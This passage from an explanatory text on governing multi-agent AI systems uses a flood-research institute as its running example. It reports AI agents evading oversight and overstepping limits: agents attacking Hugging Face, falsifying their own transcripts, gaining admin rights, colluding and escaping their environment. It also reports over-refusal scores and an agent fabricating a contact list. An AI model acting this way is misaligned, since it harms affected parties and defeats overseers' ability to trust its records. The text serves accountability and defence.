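Suppose one point is worth €1,000 and payments go into the institute's central budget. If the departments report honestly, X wins. Without Public Advice, the other two departments would have chosen Y, which is worth 8 points to them, over X, which is worth 4. Public Advice therefore pays the difference of 4 points, or €4,000. This leaves it with 10 − 4 = 6 points, more than the 4 it would have got from Y.

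If Modelling lies and claims Y is worth 8 to it, it gets Y. But X is worth 13 to the other two departments and Y only 8, so Modelling has to pay the difference of 5 to gain 3, and lying no longer makes sense.

Two departments can still cheat together. If Measurements and Modelling both claim that Y is worth 20, Y wins, and neither pays anything because Y would have won with only the other's report. The rule also assumes that money matters equally to all departments, which isn't true if one has a much larger budget.

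In a follow-up paper with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) suggest inferring people's preferences from choices that have consequences for them. If Modelling really values equal shares so highly, it should be willing to spend some of its own staff time on making them work. In a vote with three people and three options, a person can gain from voting strategically under one-third of the possible preferences. That share falls to one-ninth if voting for an option also gives the voter an immediate benefit that counts as much as the group's decision.

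The paper uses Microsoft's chatbot Tay as an example. In 2016, pranksters taught it within a day to post racist comments. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where such comments would have had consequences for the writer.

The rules compare as follows:

| Rule | What it assumes about comparing wishes | How a department can distort it |
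|---|---|---|
| Sum | A gain of one point matters equally to every department | Exaggerate the difference between the plans |
| Worst-off | The manager can tell which department would be worst off | Claim that the plan it dislikes is worth nothing to it |
| Majority | Nothing, because only each department's own ranking counts | With three or more plans, vote for a second choice |
| Sum with payments | Money matters equally to every department | Lie together with another department |

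None of the rules ensures that a report is true. The manager can check some of what is reported herself by asking, for example, how much computing time Modelling used last month. If there are two plans and the departments have similar stakes, a vote is the simplest way to decide. If one department has far more at stake, the sum is better, but only if there is evidence for the numbers.

### Confidentiality between principals

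An agent that combines people's wishes has to learn things that they may not want each other to know. For example, if the orchestrator announces that plan X scored 14 points, and Public Advice already knows that Modelling gave it 1, Public Advice can work out that Measurements gave it 3. Announcing only the winning plan would reveal less.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether agents keep confidential information from the wrong people. In one example, an agent guards a salary database that only the personnel director may see. Others ask for the contents, sometimes pretending to have permission or pressuring the agent. The agent gets one score for privacy and another for helping the people who have access.

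Many models did well on either privacy or helpfulness, but not both. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for privacy but only 60.4 for helpfulness, because it often refused people who had a right to the information. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 91.1 for privacy and 84.1 for helpfulness. GLM-5.3 scored 98.1 and 92.9, so an agent can keep information private and still be helpful.

Testing whether an agent protects private information takes more than a single question. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 by the tenth. The results also depend on who else takes part. GPT-5.2 leaked information in 32 percent of conversations when it talked to an attacker alone, but in none when legitimate users were present. Claude Sonnet 4.5's privacy score, by contrast, dropped about three times as much when other people took part.

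*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) studies a similar problem, in which an agent represents one principal while talking to someone whose interests may differ. Its benchmark of 75 multi-turn tasks checks whether the agent leaks its principal's information and whether it refuses the principal's reasonable requests.

When agents share a store, an agent is least likely to leak a secret it has never read. Suppose Measurements is planning to close a gauge that Modelling relies on, and hasn't told anyone. The platform should keep the plan in a folder that only Measurements' own agents can open. It should check permissions itself, because an agent that can read the folder may repeat its contents in a summary or a handoff note. An agent that has worked on the plan should start with an empty history before it does anything for Modelling. Any notes from the earlier job should stay in the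 restricted folder.

Sometimes another team needs to know a secret, however, as Modelling would if the closure made a flood forecast unsafe. The agent should then tell the head of Measurements about the conflict and ask her to inform Modelling or take the matter to the manager. The manager can test whether the agents keep ordinary secrets by putting a harmless invented fact in Measurements' folder and asking about it from a Modelling account over ten rounds. She should also ask from a Measurements account, to check that the agents still share the fact with people who are allowed to see it.

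### Rules, bargaining or a person

The manager can have agents follow a fixed order of priority, negotiate, or refer a conflict to people.

| Method | When it works well | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | One principal clearly owns the matter, or the answer can't wait | It ignores how much the others stand to lose |
| Negotiation | Each side has something of its own to trade, and no outsider bears the cost | The stronger agent gets the better deal, or the agents give up what their principals wanted |
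| Referral | The stakes are high, outsiders could suffer, or no rule fits | It takes time, and people may stop reading if agents refer everything |

A fixed order doesn't have to follow seniority. Yang and colleagues used a fixed order in their tests but say it is not a recommendation. They think authority should come from things such as ownership, delegation and consent, and that people should be able to contest an agent's decision.

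Resolving Thursday's disagreement takes all three methods. Public Advice can't outvote Measurements on Measurements' own data, so the order to stop using the gauge stands. The computing time belongs to Modelling, which can trade it. The agents for the two departments can work out a repayment, such as twelve hours next week, and the two heads can approve it.

People should decide whether the council gets a figure before anyone has inspected the gauge. The decision matters to the residents, who have no agent, and the departments can't settle it by trading. The orchestrator should send the manager a short message with the options, what each department wants, what could happen to the residents, and when the council meets. The options include publishing nothing, or publishing a range that covers the readings both with and without the 12-centimetre correction, along with a warning about the gauge.

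The manager prefers the range and asks the head of Measurements to lift her order for this one report. She agrees, as long as the warning is on the first page. If neither had answered by Friday, the agents should have sent nothing, because a late report is easier to fix than a wrong one that the council has already acted on.

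## Assigning responsibility and keeping records

Suppose the range sent to the council on Friday was wrong, the council relied on it and decided not to buy pumps, and cellars on the harbour road flooded a month later. The residents can't fine or dismiss an agent or collect damages from it, so a person or organisation has to answer for the agents' actions. The institute also needs records of those actions.

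### Who answers for what

The manager should name the responsible people before any agent acts for several departments, because everyone has a reason to blame someone else once something has gone wrong.

| What goes wrong | Who answers inside the institute |
|---|---|
| The platform lets an agent open a folder it should not see | The operations manager, who runs the platform |
| An agent deletes a file because its owner gave it permissions it didn't need | The agent's owner |
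| An agent correctly carries out an improper request | The head of the department that made the request |
| Every agent keeps to its rules and harm still follows | The person who set the rules or approved the result |

The idea of an owner comes from *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which Australia's industry department published in August. They recommend linking every agent's identity to a named person who oversees its configuration and behaviour. On a shared platform, that person often isn't the one instructing the agent. For example, a technician in Measurements might own the cleaning agent while it works on a request from Public Advice.

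The last row of the table is the hardest case. Suppose the institute has 40 hours of computing time each night, and the manager allows each of the eight agents five hours. One night they all use their full allowance, and nothing is left for the routine flood warning at dawn. No agent broke a rule, and the failure can't be traced to any one of them. The manager is responsible, because the limits she set added up to all 40 hours.

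Reid and colleagues list three reasons people fail to trace an outcome to an agent. The records may be incomplete, the decisive step may be hard to find in complete records, or there may be no decisive step. Better records help with the first two problems but not the third. Reid and colleagues therefore suggest assigning accountability to roles in advance, such as the owner of a system or the person who approves its output.

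There is also a risk that nobody acts because many could. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) compare this to the bystander effect, in which people are less likely to help when others are present. They expect the problem to be more complicated among AI systems because some harms arise from the group and are hard to attribute to any one member.

### Following the wrong figure back

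The report gave a range of 3 to 6 flood days a year for the harbour road, but the correct range was 6 to 11. The forecasting agent was supposed to run the forecast once on the clean readings and once with 12 centimetres subtracted. Before it started, another agent saved a new version of the file with the 12 centimetres already subtracted. The run meant to use the clean readings therefore used readings that were 12 centimetres too low, and the other run subtracted the 12 centimetres a second time.

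The manager starts from the published report and works backwards.

| Question | Record | What she finds | If the record is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who released the figure? | Approval of the report | She approved it herself on Friday | Nobody can show that a person checked it |
| Which readings did the forecast use? | Forecast log, with file versions | Version 9 in both runs, instead of version 8 | The forecast looks correct and the search ends here |
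| Who made version 9? | The store's log, with a separate identity for each agent | A helper that the cleaning agent had started | The change appears under the cleaning agent's name, but its own history contains no such change |
| Who told the helper to do it? | The written assignment | The cleaning agent wrote "apply the approved correction" | The helper seems to have acted on its own |
| Had anyone approved it? | The approval, with its scope | The head of Measurements had approved a trial on a copy of version 8 | It is her memory against an agent's message |

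The file version is her most important record. Without it, she would see a forecast that ran properly on a file with the right name, and she would have no reason to check whether the readings had changed.

Three errors led to the wrong range, starting with the garbled approval found in the trail. The cleaning agent turned permission for a trial into permission for a correction, and the helper did what its assignment said. The platform let the helper replace a file that needed approval, and the forecasting agent took the newest file without checking its version. Avoiding any one of these errors would have prevented the wrong range, so even a complete trail doesn't settle who is responsible. Under the institute's rules, the cleaning agent's owner answers for the assignment and the manager for the missing check. The institute as a whole answers to the council and the residents.

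A record of where a file came from can also stop an error while work is under way. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital environment. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, which other agents took as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list over four days, though people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. A label showing that an agent had just created the file, with no source, would have made the mistake easier to spot.

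### Identities and logs

Each running agent needs its own identity. If eight copies of a model share one, the log won't show which copy changed a file. Agents also shouldn't use a person's login, because the log would then record their actions as that person's.

Even when agents have separate identities, it can be impossible to tell which person an agent was acting for. Reid and colleagues give the example of an agent that serves several people but doesn't record whose request it is working on. This applies to most of the institute's agents, so the platform should attach the requesting department to every task and every action under it.

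They recommend logging actions, handoffs, intermediate outputs and the relevant context. They also suggest recording what an agent inferred from a message as well as the message itself. In the flood case, an entry reading "I take this to mean that Measurements has approved the change" would have led the manager straight to the misunderstanding.

The log must also be tamper-evident, meaning that nobody can alter it unnoticed. One common method gives each entry a fingerprint, a short code computed from its text and from the fingerprint before it:

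hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Changing entry 40 changes its fingerprint and therefore every later one. If the institute keeps a copy of the latest fingerprint where the agents can't alter it, it can detect the change. But this method only detects changes to what was already logged, so it can't detect that an entry was false from the start.

When two organisations' agents work together, each organisation usually keeps its own log, so the record can stop where work passes from one to the other. Suppose the council's own agent had asked for the flood figure and shortened the warning before passing it on. The institute could show what it sent, but not what the council's staff read. Reid and colleagues propose identities that both sides can check and a shared log in which each organisation signs the entries for its own agents. The signature prevents an organisation from later disowning its account, though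 it doesn't prove that an action took place.

### What investigators could learn from OpenAI's records

The investigation of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 shows what good records make possible. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. On the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI added a much broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. It also gave them 1.2 million entries from the message board. Many were fragments of files, and the investigators pieced the entries together into more than 70,000 messages and files.

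They tested how complete the transcripts were by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the action that had written each one. From this they estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. Any operator can run the same test by picking random changes in the shared store and looking for each one in the agents' logs.

The investigators at first thought "PHASEONE" in the messages meant a stage of a project, and didn't learn until their third visit that it was the name of an agent, usually the group's main coordinator. The transcripts also had no times for individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed them and checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions.

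At least 96 transcripts contained false records, because agents had found a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. The investigators found only small, obvious tests of this method, but they could have missed subtler cases. By 19 July, agents had also gained administrator rights over the system that held the message board, and OpenAI copied the board the next day. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents had altered the messages, but can't rule it out. The program that records an agent's actions should therefore run where the agent has no access.

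Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so people could not feasibly read them all. At 20,000 tokens an hour, a person would need about 65,000 hours, or more than 30 working years, to read 1,300 transcripts of one million tokens each. The investigators instead used GPT-5.6 Sol agents, at an estimated cost of about $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI provided free.

These agents produced over a thousand pages of analysis, with serious errors. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third reported that an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a code change, but didn't make clear that the change was malicious. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack had run on the same model as the investigators' agents, and the investigators couldn't rule out that their own agents were misleading them. An institute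 that uses agents to read its logs should pick a different model from the one under investigation, and have a person check the entries the conclusion depends on.

Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, nearly all about what the agents did and why. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs, as well as the agents' earlier behaviour in training and their later break-in to OpenAI's systems. The report therefore provides good evidence about the agents but very little about which people or decisions at OpenAI were at fault. The investigators took no payment for the work, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They also acknowledge that they made some drafting and editing choices partly with an eye to the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in.

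The institute could avoid some of these limits by deciding now how long to keep its logs and which outsider may read them after an incident. It could also agree now that the outsider may ask about staff decisions as well as about the agents.

### Three ways to sort the risks

Records help after a failure, but the manager also needs a list of failures to prepare for. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, cover the simplest setting, in which one organisation controls every agent. They wrote it at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, with government support, and they describe six ways for a group to fail:

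- Agents pass on and reinforce one another's errors.
- Messages lose information or get misread.
- Agents built on similar models share a weakness.
- Agents agree with each other instead of judging independently.
- An agent wrongly assumes what another knows or wants.
- Agents pursue sensible goals of their own and together produce a bad result.

The 2025 report covers how to find and measure these risks but doesn't recommend ways to address them. It advises testing in stages, from simulations to limited use, and combining several kinds of evidence, because no single test of a group is very reliable. It focuses on agents that make mistakes and covers agents that deceive in much less detail.

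The 2026 report, by the same team with one more author, adds the treatments and extends the scope to agents from different organisations. It sorts platforms by how much governance the agents share.

| Setting | Example | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs every agent | The institute's eight agents | The institute |
| Several organisations accept common rules | The council's agent joins the platform under a contract | Each organisation for its own agents, and whoever runs the common rules |
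| No common authority | An institute agent answers unknown agents on the internet | The institute for its own agent, and otherwise only voluntary standards and public infrastructure |

Reid and colleagues recommend that agents within one organisation exchange forms with fixed fields instead of free text. This may not be enough between organisations, because the two sides can read the same field differently. In their example, a buyer's agent orders "18" of a coffee product for "03-07-2026", meaning 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier's agent reads the order as 18 crates on 3 July. The organisations therefore also have to agree on what each field means, test their agents together and settle in advance how to resolve disputes.

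An operator can move into a harder setting without noticing. If the council starts using an agent to write its requests, the institute's agents are dealing with an agent the manager doesn't control, even though nothing on her platform has changed.

Hammond and colleagues classify failures among AI agents by what the agents are trying to achieve. Agents with the same goal can fail to work together (miscoordination), agents with different goals can fail to cooperate (conflict), and agents can cooperate where people don't want them to (collusion). Seven risk factors make these failures more likely.

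| Risk factor | What it could look like at the institute |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Only the cleaning agent has read the maintenance note |
| Network effects | One false forum post reaches every project |
| Selection pressures | Departments keep whichever agent obtains the most computing time, however it does so |
| Destabilising dynamics | Each agent asks for the computers more often because the others do |
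| Commitment and trust | Modelling won't lend time because it can't be sure of getting it back |
| Emergent agency | Agents with harmless separate permissions can together publish an unapproved report |
| Multi-agent security | An email to one agent contains an instruction that it passes to the others |

The two approaches overlap heavily, and the 2026 report takes its types of collusion from Hammond and colleagues. But the approaches are useful for different jobs. The taxonomy's nearest label for what Modelling's agent did when it ran a forecast for Public Advice is collusion, which describes the problem but doesn't suggest a fix. Reid and colleagues would call Modelling's agent a confused deputy, an agent that uses its own permissions for another agent that lacks them. They would fix this by checking, at each step, that a principal has authorised the action. The taxonomy is better for noticing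 what a list of controls leaves out, such as the effect of rewarding whichever agent gets its way.

The July incident shows a weakness in sorting by governance. The 2026 report introduces collusion and escape from the permitted environment in the setting with several organisations, yet OpenAI's agents did both while one company controlled all of them. Reid and colleagues allow a department or team to count as an organisation, but even that wouldn't cover copies of a model working on one company's test. The manager should therefore read the chapters on the harder settings too, even though she runs only the simplest.

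### Law and official guidance

Liability law wasn't written for groups of agents. According to Hammond and colleagues, liability often depends on whether someone with a duty of care failed to take reasonable care. If neither the developer nor the user of an agent intended a harm or should have expected it, neither may be liable. In early 2025, they found few court decisions on what developers and users should expect of agents. The July incident and others like it will make it harder to claim that such behaviour was unforeseeable.

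If several parties are liable, courts can apply the existing rule of joint and several liability. A resident with €20,000 of damage could claim all of it from the institute, and the institute could then try to recover a share from, say, the company that supplied a faulty agent. This spares the resident from working out which agent did what, but it doesn't help if no one is liable.

The EU's AI Act assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its authority in the course of its work. These roles fit an institute that buys an agent from one company. But if its agent and the council's agent cause harm together, there are two deployers and perhaps two providers, and the Act's roles apply to each system separately.

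For systems it classes as high-risk, the Act will require automatic logging, and deployers will have to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. It also calls for these systems to withstand errors that arise from interaction with other systems. Those other systems could include an agent from another firm, so this provision applies to groups of agents, but it doesn't set out how two firms should divide responsibility or combine their logs. Lawyers would have to interpret it broadly to settle those questions, and a system that prepares a flood report for a council may not count as high-risk.

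Regulators could also use tests of whole groups of agents. Hammond and colleagues note that tests of single models already help determine which ones need closer scrutiny, as under Article 51 of the AI Act. Testing groups would require competing developers to run their agents together, which commercial secrecy makes difficult. Hammond and colleagues suggest that governments could help arrange these tests.

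Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority released its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. Reid and colleagues recommend it as guidance on governing single agents, along with advice from the Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners. They treat such guidance as a foundation and say operators must add measures for interactions between agents. Their own report isn't law either, and it doesn't commit the Australian government to anything.

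Mature identity standards can already link an agent to its owner within one organisation, but different suppliers' products may not recognise each other's identities across organisations, and no institution is clearly responsible for connecting them. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, requires logging the full chain of actions, but it does not require firms to share a log.

### Regulating the agent, the platform or the organisation

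Lawmakers who want to fill these gaps have to decide who should bear the main duties. They could assign them to the companies that develop agents, the platforms where agents meet, or the organisations that use agents.

The case for regulating the agent is that only its developer controls its training. A flaw in a model can appear in every copy, and no deployer can remove it. Hammond and colleagues suggest that development standards could warn against training in settings that reward strategic behaviour and deception. But a model that passes every test alone may still behave badly in a group. Developers may also have little control over how people use models they have released openly.

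A platform's operator can observe interactions that no single participant sees, and can act on them at once. Stock exchanges, for example, automatically pause trading when prices move too sharply. An operator can similarly cap each agent's use of a shared resource. Without a cap, an organisation that limits its own agents' use just leaves more for the others. But agents on the open internet may have no common platform, and an operator may know too little about a task's purpose to judge easily whether the result is harmful.

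The deploying organisation chose the task, granted the permissions and benefits from the work. A resident can also identify and sue it. However, it can't inspect other organisations' agents, and it may profit from the harm. A study by Assad and colleagues, cited by Reid and colleagues, found that margins in German petrol markets with two or three sellers rose by roughly 36 percent after sellers adopted pricing algorithms. Those algorithms weren't language models, but a seller whose AI agent keeps prices high has just as little reason to look into how it does so.

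Someone who has suffered harm should be able to claim first against the organisation that deployed the agents, so that they don't have to find out which model or message was at fault. This works only if the organisation can recover its costs from others who were to blame, and for that it needs records it can't produce alone. Platforms should therefore have a duty to keep logs and records of agents' identities, and developers should have a duty to deal with flaws that appear across many copies of a model. The duties differ because the three parties control different things, and a single party with all the duties would be responsible for things it couldn't see or change.

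The institute both operates its platform and deploys agents on it, so it has both sets of duties. If the council's agent is to join, the manager and the council should first agree in writing on who owns each agent, which log counts as the common record, how quickly each side must report a failure, and who pays the residents while the two sides work out how much each owes.
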